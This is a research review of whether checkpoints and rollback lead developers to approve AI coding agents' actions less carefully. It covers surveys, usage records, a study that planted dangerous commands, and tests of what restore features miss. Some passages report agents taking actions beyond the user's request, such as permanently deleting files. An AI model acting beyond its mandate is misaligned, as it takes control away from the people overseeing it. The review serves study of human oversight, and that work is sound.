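*Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) shows how large such effects can be. In the study, 72 students rearranged coloured blocks to match a pattern. Some moved a block by pressing an arrow key, and others had to type a command, which took about 2.5 seconds longer. The students who typed made an average of 35.8 moves per puzzle, compared with 44.6 for the others. They also wrongly claimed to have finished less often (0.09 times per puzzle, compared with 0.16), but they took longer to finish.

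The habit can persist after conditions change. *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by O'Hara and Payne in which people who learned the eight-puzzle when moves were hard to make kept solving it efficiently after moves became easier. The experiment did not test the opposite switch. If habits carry over in that direction too, a developer used to checkpoints may be too casual on a system without them.

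Easy undo can also help people think. Neth and Payne (2002), in *Thinking by Doing?*, asked 44 students to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, in as few moves as possible. Some of the students had an exploration mode. While they held down the Shift key, their moves didn't count, and the computer reversed them all when they let go. These students solved the puzzle in fewer counted moves than students who had the same instructions but no exploration mode. They used the mode to plan their moves in the puzzle in front of them, but showed no clear sign of learning more about the puzzle in general.

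These students still had a reason to be careful, because their real moves counted. The exploration mode was a separate place to experiment, much like a database branch. Users are in a similar position if they let an agent work on a branch and check the result before applying it to the live database, but not if they let it change the live database and trust that they can restore it.

### Does a pause make people check?

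Users can check an action when they get an approval prompt, but they may have no reason to. *Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016) examined whether a forced pause would help people catch errors. In the laboratory, 33 students copied six-digit numbers and had to check each one before confirming it. On some trials, the software secretly swapped two of the digits before the check. The researchers compared how many of these planted errors people corrected with different pauses.

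| Pause before the confirm button worked | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 3 seconds | 62% |
| 6 seconds | 65% |

Without a pause, students missed about two-thirds of the errors, even though the screen told them to check. They caught nearly twice as many with a three-second pause, and only slightly more than that with a six-second pause.

Gould and colleagues suspected that the students had checked because they had nothing else to do, so they repeated the experiment with 202 paid online workers, who used their own computers and had pauses of up to ten seconds. Longer pauses still reduced missed errors, but pause length accounted for only about 3% of the variation, compared with 13% in the laboratory. Of the 195 workers in the analysis, 91 switched to another window during a pause, 880 times in all. The researchers estimated that a pause of as little as half a second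 could lead a worker to switch once in 80 trials. The workers thought that the pause had made them more accurate, but the results gave little support for this.

Longer delays can help when the task gives people something to think about. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) gave 20 people a planning problem and locked 12 of them out of the computer after each set of results. People with a five-minute lockout did better work in less time than those with free access. An eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users.

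Giving people a reason to plan is more reliable than forcing them to. Chambers required students to enter at least three moves of the eight-puzzle at a time and found no overall improvement. On the first puzzle, these students did worse than those who entered single moves. In later experiments, a scoreboard that rewarded looking ahead led to more efficient solutions. Similarly, an operator that wants careful approvals may get little from extra prompts if users have nothing to gain by reading them.

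Adding delay or effort to checking has the opposite effect, because people check less. In another part of their experiment, Waldron and colleagues covered the target pattern and made students wait 2.5 seconds to see it. Students looked at it about 5 times per puzzle, compared with 49 when it was always visible, and wrongly said they had finished about three times as often. Gray and Fu (2000), in *The influence of Source and Cost of Information Access*, found something similar with a simulated video recorder. People who had to click to see a programme's details did so 149 times just before entering a setting, but only 33 times just afterwards to verify it. They trusted their memory more than their results justified. A slow or confusing display of an agent's changes could therefore lead users to check less, whether or not they can undo those changes.

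### From puzzles to approving an agent's actions

The general direction of these results probably applies to agents. People put less thought into an action when it is easy to undo, and delays of a few seconds are enough to change how much thought they give it. The online version of Gould's experiment resembles working with an agent, since the user usually has something else to do while the agent runs. A short pause before an unusual deletion might therefore help, but long or frequent pauses would probably lead the user to switch to another task.

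The size of the effect in the puzzle experiments doesn't carry over to agents. Someone solving a puzzle chooses each move, whereas an agent's user judges a plan the agent has made. Spending less effort on that judgement could mean reading commands less closely, writing vaguer instructions or no longer looking at all, and the puzzle experiments don't show which. Undo also restores a puzzle exactly, and the player knows how much effort it takes. An agent's user may wrongly believe that an action can be undone.

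Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, too, had little to lose from errors, so Maheshri and Winston's objection to driving simulators also applies here. People might be much more careful with their employer's database than with a row of digits. Or months of similar prompts might make them less careful through habituation, which has little time to develop in a session of under an hour.

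The experiments' main limitation is that they measured planning, moves and missed errors, but not the net loss after recovery, so they can't show how much greater risk-taking offsets the benefit of undo. To estimate this, researchers could give developers the same agent with and without a working undo feature, plant harmful actions among its proposals, and compare how many the developers approve and how much damage remains after recovery. Unlike police reports, an agent's logs could include uneventful approvals as well as accidents.

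### When somebody else pays

In most of the cases so far, the person who becomes less careful also bears the loss. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) consider instead the developer who decides how sure an agent must be before it acts. They argue that easy recovery could tempt developers to make agents less careful, and call this the "paradox of safe recovery".

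1. An agent can't be certain what its user wants, so it can only estimate how well a proposed action matches the user's intent. The developer sets a minimum level of confidence, below which the agent has to stop and ask.
2. Questions annoy users, and people who see too many of them begin to approve without reading.
3. The developer adds automatic recovery. If an agent sets aside money for a purchase that falls through, for example, the system releases the money and tries again in the background.
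4. Each visible mistake now costs almost nothing, so the developer lowers the minimum confidence to spare users some questions.
5. The agent guesses more and fails more often, but recovery hides most of the failures.
6. The developer gains a smoother product, while others pay for the computing, the infrastructure and the wider risks of constant rollbacks.

The reversible parts of a task can also affect how people treat the irreversible parts. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then has to send documents to the letting agency. The agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor halts the process, and the user forfeits the deposit. Software can cancel a pending charge but can't get that deposit back. If a developer lowers the confidence requirement for the whole task because most steps are easy to undo,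 more users may lose deposits.

It is more useful to distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, although Bhatia and Neuman treat them as the same effect. Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because an activity seems safer, even if they bear every loss themselves. Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because others bear part of the loss. A developer who stops reviewing edits to a personal project because it has checkpoints is showing risk compensation. An employee who approves deletions freely because an administrator will have to restore the data is showing moral hazard, as is the company in the paradox.

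Suppose that asking the user costs $1 in time and annoyance, that the user always answers correctly, and that a wrong action costs $100. The agent should then act without asking only when it is at least 99% confident, because a 1% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $1. If recovery reduces the cost of a wrong action to $10, the requirement falls to 90%. Lowering it is reasonable even for someone who pays the full $10. But if the developer pays only $2 and users or other companies pay the rest, a requirement of just 50% best serves the developer's own interest. At 50% confidence, the agent may accept an expected total loss of $5 to avoid a $1 question.

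The fall from 99% to 90% is justified compensation, and the further fall to 50% is moral hazard. Better information about what undo can restore helps a user who has false beliefs about recovery, but it doesn't help much against moral hazard, because the developer may already know exactly how often recovery fails. Reducing moral hazard requires changing who bears the losses. For instance, Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback should count against the reputation of the agent that caused it.

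Developers have some reasons to resist the temptation. A company that runs its own agents pays for at least some of the repeated work, and one whose agent often guesses wrong may lose customers. But these pressures are weakest when recovery is quick and silent, because customers can't object to failures they never see. Cline's advice to auto-approve and restore later uses similar reasoning, but Cline addresses it to users, who will bear many of the losses and can see what they are giving up.

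Bhatia and Neuman present the moral hazard as a hypothesis. They say that researchers still debate risk compensation even in road safety, and that they have not measured the effect in working multi-agent systems. They raise it now because developers are rapidly creating the conditions for it. A company could begin to test the hypothesis by using its own records to compare its agents' confidence requirements before and after it added automatic recovery. Counting rollbacks would not be enough, because the number would also rise if users gave the agents harder work.

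## What do developers let coding agents do without close review?

In 2026, several groups asked developers what they let coding agents do, and Anthropic published records of what its users approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of approval habits. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

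### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues recruited participants for five weeks in August and September 2026, through social media (mainly LinkedIn) and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and rejected almost two-thirds. Some were incomplete or duplicates, some failed attention checks, and 251 came from social media recruits who finished in under 13 minutes. The team then read 38 suspicious responses and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This strict screening may have removed some honest answers, but the main results pointed the same way in both groups of recruits.

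Half of the remaining developers used agents every day, and 38% worked on production systems, the live systems a business runs on. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, although a sample of this size can't rule out a fairly large difference. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands and changes to production settings without close review.

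Git and checkpoints can restore code, but they can't undo much of what a command does outside the code. So a developer who reviews the code closely but skims the commands is most careful with the work that is easiest to undo.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

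These are developers' own accounts of a typical recent month. Wu and colleagues didn't ask which actions they had approved in advance through their settings, so some may have answered only about the prompts they still saw. Approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer who has seen an agent run the same test command 50 times has little to gain from reading it again.

Developers appear more cautious in other surveys. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system. The surveys can both be right, because developers can require approval with a single decision, but reading the prompts takes attention every day. In Wu's survey, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before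 risky actions, almost the same share as often approved something without close review.

### Do safeguards lead developers to delegate more?

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half rated testing and documentation 4 or 5, but only 34% rated planning that high. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2%.

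The researchers compared each of the 11 autonomy ratings with each of the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more often without close review, though the correlations were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43). So the developers who delegated most did not make up for it by reading the remaining prompts more closely.

They did not use more safeguards either. None of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant link. This does not support a simple risk-compensation explanation, in which developers with more protection let their agents do more.

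This is a weak test of rollback, however. The 110 pairs cover 11 activities, which implies ten safeguards. The article describes four: approval or warnings before risky actions, limits on access, extra human review of high-risk changes, and logging. It doesn't say whether rollback was among the others. The four it describes prevent or detect harm, but testing the makers' claim requires a measure that makes harm easier to undo. Real effects could also cancel out if cautious people adopt more safeguards and delegate less. And because the researchers corrected for many comparisons, a correlation would have needed to be at least about 0.25 to be statistically significant in a sample of 200.

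More direct evidence comes from the survey's open question about what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

| What developers asked for | More autonomy (175 answers) | One thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% | 60% |
| Seeing what the agent does and why | 35% | 13% |
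| Limits on what the agent may do | 34% | 11% |
| Limiting or undoing the damage of mistakes | 19% | 8% |

Rollback is therefore a reason for some developers to give agents broader permissions, including one who wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". But only 34 people gave this kind of answer, and the category includes sandboxes as well as rollback and checkpoints. More than three times as many asked for an agent that gets the work right. The 19% could understate interest in undo, since people had to think of it unprompted, and those who already had good checkpoints had less reason to ask for them.

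Ninety developers answered both questions, so comparing their answers is fairer. They asked for limits much more often when the question was about autonomy (32%, compared with 12%), but mentioned reversibility about equally often in both (13% and 9%). Developers seem to think of limits more readily than undo when they consider letting an agent do more.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found clearer signs that protection lowers scrutiny. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. Risk compensation predicts this, but it is also sensible, since a sandbox limits the harm.

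Developers were more cautious about deletion. Even with the option of backups, 69% were less likely to grant a request to delete files, and 23% would never grant one. One interviewee relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable but still questioned every deletion and preferred to do the justified ones by hand. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people do consider whether they can undo an action, although they don't report what percentage do.

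According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check by the reviewing model, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands and actions outside the folder still go to the reviewing model unless another rule allows them. The exemption for file edits applies whether or not the user has committed anything.

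### What people approve in practice

Usage records don't rely on developers' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come only from people finding a setting they had wanted all along.

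Anthropic also had a model classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that its business customers had built. The model classified 80% of the actions as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having some human involvement, and only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% figure supports the view that most actions don't need a person's approval, but a task can involve many actions. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The model also classified each action from its immediate context, which would rarely show whether a usable backup existed, so some deletions that looked recoverable may not have been.

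Users accept nearly everything Claude Code proposes. Anthropic's engineers first reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can.

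A high acceptance rate is consistent with careful review, because if one proposed action in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99%. To measure how well people review, researchers have to plant a harmful action and see who catches it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The reviewing model in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

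Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not protecting their own projects and might have been more careful at work. Still, the 13.6% catch rate is far below the 80% in the earlier worked example. At the lower rate, a $5 review stops being worth its cost once recovery works about 64% of the time, instead of 94%. But someone who clicks through prompts isn't spending $5 on each one. If a glance costs ten cents and catches the same share of harmful actions, it is worth making until recovery works about 99.8% of the time.

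People can do better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, people caught about two-thirds of the threats. The comparison is rough because the commands weren't the same as Anthropic's, but players presumably expect threats, while someone in the middle of a coding task doesn't. Many of Anthropic's testers could probably have recognised the dangerous command if they had been looking for danger when they read it.

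### Why do people review so lightly?

Believing that actions can be undone is only one possible reason developers approve them without close review, and approval records don't show what developers thought they could restore. The best-known alternative is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they have seen one like it. A third of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

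That fall is consistent with habituation, but testers who approved commands quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts than those who read carefully. Even early in a session, testers missed five in every six dangerous commands, so either they already had the habit when they started or something else explains most of the misses.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also raises doubts about a simple version of habituation. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

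| How the group gave permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 46% |
| Set their own rules first (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 60% |

The first group did best, which suggests that the number of prompts wasn't the main problem. People who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that triggered a prompt. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, which would be a form of risk compensation, but Yan didn't test that explanation. The sessions took about 11 minutes, so they provide little evidence about habits that form over months. Yan also recruited extra people later for the third group only, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

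Trust is another explanation, and sometimes a good reason to review less. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 32% watched an agent less closely after it had repeatedly performed well. If an agent really makes fewer mistakes, each review prevents less harm. Trust and habituation both grow with use, so either could explain equally well why auto-approval rises with experience. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

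Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently don't trust the agent to choose the right approach every time. The implications for safety are less clear, because people may reject a plan simply to get a different design.

Approval prompts can also be too hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. Reading such prompts carefully achieves little, so developers may reasonably stop doing it.

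Several of Salerno's interviewees blamed deadlines. One, with three hours to deliver, said "I'm not going to read anything" and relied on testing the result. In the survey, 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but that answer doesn't separate the three causes. Wu and colleagues found that half of developers sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and that these developers tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. Wu's result concerns code, however, and neither team compared the same people with and without a deadline.

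Developers may sometimes review an agent's work less closely because little is at stake. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers let agents work freely on prototypes and demonstrations, where mistakes matter less. This is similar to the makers' argument for rollback, except that the developer has little to lose even if nothing can be restored.

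### From approving to watching

Experienced users may also supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action. This would explain why both auto-approval and interruptions rise with experience, and Anthropic interprets its own figures this way. 57% of developers in Wu's survey and 69% in Salerno's said they watched agents and intervened when necessary. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 21 experienced engineers preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

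The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer oversight than it seems, because the rate would rise with auto-approval even if people watched no more closely than before. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt, while people on auto-approve can stop it only by interrupting.

Developers also interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's records, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

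Watching an agent work helps a developer catch mistakes that develop slowly, such as a redesign that goes in the wrong direction over ten minutes. But a command that deletes a table may finish before anyone reacts, and stopping the agent doesn't bring the table back. A developer who switches from approving actions to watching therefore depends more on rollback. If the developer also switched because of rollback, it is hard to tell whether relying on rollback caused the switch or resulted from it.

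Lack of awareness can't explain light review, since developers who had heard of incidents approved more. Long sessions can't explain all of it, since testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because trust, habituation and a shift from approving actions to watching the agent would all lead experienced users to approve more. A belief that mistakes can be undone could have the same effect if people gradually learn to rely on checkpoints.

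### A direct test

An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for undo. Yan and Anthropic come closest. Both planted unwanted actions and counted how many people approved them, but neither varied whether people could undo an action.

Researchers could give paid developers the same agent and the same project, and assign them at random to three groups:

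1. The first group has no undo feature.
2. The second has a working checkpoint with an ordinary restore button.
3. The third has the same checkpoint, and each approval prompt states whether the checkpoint can restore that action.

The other two groups should see a neutral line of similar length, so that the third group's prompts don't stand out just because they are longer. Everyone should be free to turn on auto-approve, and any planted action that runs as a result should count as approved.

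The agent would propose harmful actions at random points. The checkpoint could undo some of them, such as a bad edit to a file, but not others, such as dropping a database table or emailing a customer. Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt, so nothing dangerous ran, but that method can't show what people lose or recover. Showing that would require actually running the actions in a disposable copy of the project, with a fake database and mailbox.

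Comparing the first two groups on the restorable actions would show how much people relax when they have good reason to. Comparing them on the actions that the checkpoint can't restore would reveal more, because undo is no reason to relax about these. If the second group approves more of them than the first, either people are wrong about what they can restore or a habit has spread from safe actions to unsafe ones. If the difference disappears in the third group, which is told the limits, false beliefs were probably the cause. If that group still approves too much, people are probably no longer reading what they approve.

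The researchers should record approvals, refusals, mistakes that people notice later, successful restorations, time spent and the loss that remains after undo. The remaining loss matters most, because people could approve harmful actions more often and still be better off if undo removes enough of the damage.

Such a study is feasible because it would need about 600 people, fewer than Anthropic tested. With about 300 in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if people without undo refuse 14% of the planted commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and people with undo refuse 7%.

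The same study could examine the rival explanations by randomly varying other conditions within each group.

| Possible cause of light review | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The number of harmless prompts before the planted action | People catch less after many prompts, and more when a prompt looks unfamiliar |
| Trust | Whether the agent first makes an obvious but harmless mistake | People catch more after the mistake |
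| Time pressure | A bonus for finishing early | People catch less when they can earn the bonus |
| Watching instead of approving | Whether people can see the agent's work and stop it | People approve more but stop more harmful actions partway |

The hardest part would be making the participants care. Testers with nothing at stake may approve almost anything, so the experiment might not show whether undo makes people less careful. Paying them a bonus that shrinks as the final loss grows would help. A company could test this under more realistic conditions by turning checkpoints on for randomly chosen teams and following their ordinary work for several months. Since it couldn't plant real disasters, it could plant harmless actions that plainly go beyond the task, as Yan did, and count how many the developers let through.

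## What do checkpoints and backups fail to restore?

A checkpoint restores only the changes it recorded, and an agent with broad permissions can usually make changes that the checkpoint doesn't record. The makers of coding agents document many of these gaps. Researchers have found more by restoring files, databases and whole agents, then checking what came back.

### What the makers document

Because Claude Code's checkpoints cover only its file-editing tools, rewinding won't bring back a file that the agent deletes or rewrites with a shell command. Anthropic lists three other gaps:

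- Rewinding doesn't restore edits by most subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent hands part of a task. Anthropic tells users to revert those with Git.
- Claude Code normally doesn't record changes that the user makes by hand or in another session, unless they affect files that the current session has also changed.
- Rewinding skips linked files, where two paths lead to the same file, and warns the user how many it skipped. Some tools that install code packages or manage settings create such links.

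Checkpoints' failure to cover shell commands matters most for permissions, because acceptEdits mode approves move and delete commands along with file edits, and rewinding can't undo those commands. Anthropic turns on acceptEdits in the main example of its instructions for developers who add checkpoints to their own agents. A developer who chose this mode because of checkpoints could therefore approve deletions that no checkpoint covers.

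Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes these snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, and trying to rewind after that can fail with the message "No files were restored". Each user message creates only one checkpoint, so if the agent works for an hour on one message and goes wrong in the last five minutes, rewinding removes the whole hour's edits.

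Other tools save at different moments and cover different files.

| Tool | When it saves | What it saves | What it leaves out | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user message | Files that its editing tools change | Shell changes, most subagent edits, linked files | 100 checkpoints, about 30 days |
| Cursor | Before significant changes | Files that the agent modifies | The user's own edits | On the user's computer |
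| Gemini CLI | Before an approved tool changes files | All project files | Files outside the project | In the user's home folder |
| Cline | After each edit or command | All project files, even those Git doesn't track | Files outside the project | In a separate Git repository |

Cline's checkpoints let the user go back a single step. Their wider coverage takes more storage and time, so Cline suggests that people with very large projects consider turning checkpoints off if they notice slowdowns. Other limits are less visible. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reports that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default and leaves out any file larger than 10 MB. Such a file could contain a small business's whole database.

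A narrow checkpoint misses some of the agent's changes, but restoring one that covers the whole project also undoes any changes other people have made since it was taken.

Sometimes the copy exists but the user can't easily get it back. In the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, a Cursor user reported finding about 69 checkpoint folders on disk but no button to restore them. In *Cursor restore doesn't work*, another user complained that restoring in a long chat left some of the agent's changes in place, and someone replied that a more stable version was coming soon. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the faults were.

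Local History, a second way to recover files in Cursor, may also miss some changes. It comes from VS Code, the editor from which Cursor derives, and keeps versions of saved files. But according to a reply in *Agent file edits do not create a Timeline/Local History entry*, some edits by Cursor's agent bypass the save step that creates an entry. The reply tells users to rely on Cursor's checkpoints instead.

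### When a colleague edits the same file

Suppose the shop's price file lists mugs at $10 and plates at $20.

1. The agent's software saves a copy of the file.
2. The agent changes the price of mugs to $12.
3. A colleague changes the price of plates to $25.
4. The developer decides that the agent's change was wrong and restores the saved copy.

Mugs return to $10, but plates return to $20, so the colleague's change disappears.

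A three-way merge avoids this by comparing three versions of the file.

| Version | Mugs | Plates |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | $10 | $20 |
| After the agent's edit | $12 | $20 |
| Current file | $12 | $25 |
| Result of the merge | $10 | $25 |

The first two rows differ only in the price of mugs, so that is the change to undo. The second and third rows differ only in the price of plates, so that change should stay. If the colleague had instead changed mugs from $12 to $13, both differences would be on the same line. A person would then have to choose between $10 and $13, because the software couldn't determine which price the developer wanted.

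Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file in four situations, using four text files with different characters and line endings. The methods were restoring the whole file, merging, and a cautious method that restores the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. All four files gave the same result in every situation.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
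|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored exactly | Restored exactly | Restored exactly |
| A second writer edited another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| A second writer edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

In the fourth situation, the software couldn't save a copy in advance, so it withheld the agent's edit.

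The cautious method never destroyed anyone's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place until a person dealt with it. A merge works better when the edits are in different places, but it compares text, not meaning. If the colleague had used the agent's $12 mug price to set the price of a mug-and-plate bundle, the merge would return mugs to $10 but leave the bundle price based on $12.

Waghmare and Sufi designed their recovery experiments to find weak points, not to estimate failure rates. Each experiment used only two or four short samples, and the second writer always finished before anyone tried to restore. In practice, the failure rate depends largely on how many people and agents share the files. Running several agents on one project makes a later edit by another writer more likely. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's report that undo in Cursor also reverted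 the work of unrelated agents.

### Undo commands that work only in some situations

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools that agents use to work with Git and SQLite. They ran 16 scenarios with two text samples each and got the same results when they repeated the whole set. They tried to undo commits with the documented command, a soft reset, which moves the branch back by one commit without changing the files. It worked for an ordinary commit but failed in two other situations.

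In one case, the agent's commit completed a merge of two branches. Git stores information about an unfinished merge and deletes it once a commit completes the merge. The soft reset restored the branch, the files and the changes staged for the next commit, but not that information. The developer's next commit would then have no record that it had combined two branches, and the developer could later have to resolve the same conflicts again.

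In the other, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. The command removes the latest commit from the branch, whoever made it, so it removed the contributor's and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk. When the researchers added a check that the latest commit was the agent's, the software undid neither commit.

Whether an action could be fully undone in SQLite also depended on what happened after it. Dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted any rows added in the meantime. Even if nobody had used the table, dropping it left behind a small internal table when one common setting for numbering rows was on.

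A conditional update handled later changes better. In the price example, the command would be:

`UPDATE prices SET price = 10 WHERE item = 'mug' AND price = 12`

With the last condition, the command changes the price only if it is still the one the agent wrote. In the tests, this kind of command restored the agent's row and kept later edits to other rows. If somebody had since changed the agent's row too, the command matched nothing and left the later value in place. But the command needs the old value, so the software has to record it before the agent makes the change.

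Agents that operate a web browser can also lose work that nobody has saved. Waghmare and Sufi typed two drafts into test pages, closed the tab, and tried to recover the text. With the browser's command for reopening a closed tab, they got these results:

| How the page handled the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
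| Plain text box, saved for that tab only | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Formatted-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Whether a draft came back also depended on how the researchers reopened the page. When they opened its address afresh, only the page that saved after every change restored the full draft. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile gave the same result for the four plain text boxes. The researchers controlled Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browser may not explain all of the difference. Even so, no general rule about closing a tab would be right for every page, and an agent usually can't see how a page stores its drafts.

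Because of these failures, Waghmare and Sufi argue that a saved state, the authority to restore it and the absence of outside effects are not enough to call an action restorable. Anyone who makes that claim should also have tested the recovery method and protected later work. In their view, an undo command is not a sufficient reason to let an agent act alone.

### When the files come back but the agent's conclusions don't change

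Restoring a checkpoint in Cursor returns the files to an earlier state but leaves the conversation as it was. Cline and Claude Code offer this as an option. Keeping the conversation lets the agent retain what it has learned about the task, but the conversation may also contain conclusions about files that have since been reverted.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tested agents by altering files they were using and then restoring them. In the most common failure, the agent read an altered file, formed an answer, and gave the same answer after the file was restored. In 28 of 40 tasks run without a remedy, the test software stopped an early answer and restored the remaining files without signaling to the agent that its earlier reading was out of date. Correcting the outdated passages in the agent's context, or making it read the file again, gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than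 warning it.

Restoring files but not the conversation can defeat other safeguards, such as testing. Suppose an agent fixes a faulty file, runs the tests, and they pass. If the user then restores the files to a point before the fix but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the faulty file without testing it again, because the conversation still contains the passing result for the fixed version.

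Wu, Li and colleagues looked for such problems in five systems that save agents' work. They ran 347 tasks on each system, for a total of 1,735 runs. They then picked a random checkpoint from each run and restored it with the system's own tools. A run could have more than one problem.

| Problem after restoring | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated its steps and got a different result | 68% |
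| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own system that later steps needed | 67% |
| The checkpoint combined parts from different moments | 28% |
| Something outside the system had changed since the checkpoint | 11% |
| The agent had no record of an outside action that it had already taken | 2% |

These figures overstate how often restoring does harm. The researchers counted a difference if it could affect the outcome of the task, even if nothing went wrong. An agent that solves a problem differently on its second attempt may do just as well. But the last row probably understates the risk for agents that send messages or make payments, since most of the test tasks used only local files, databases and simulated settings.

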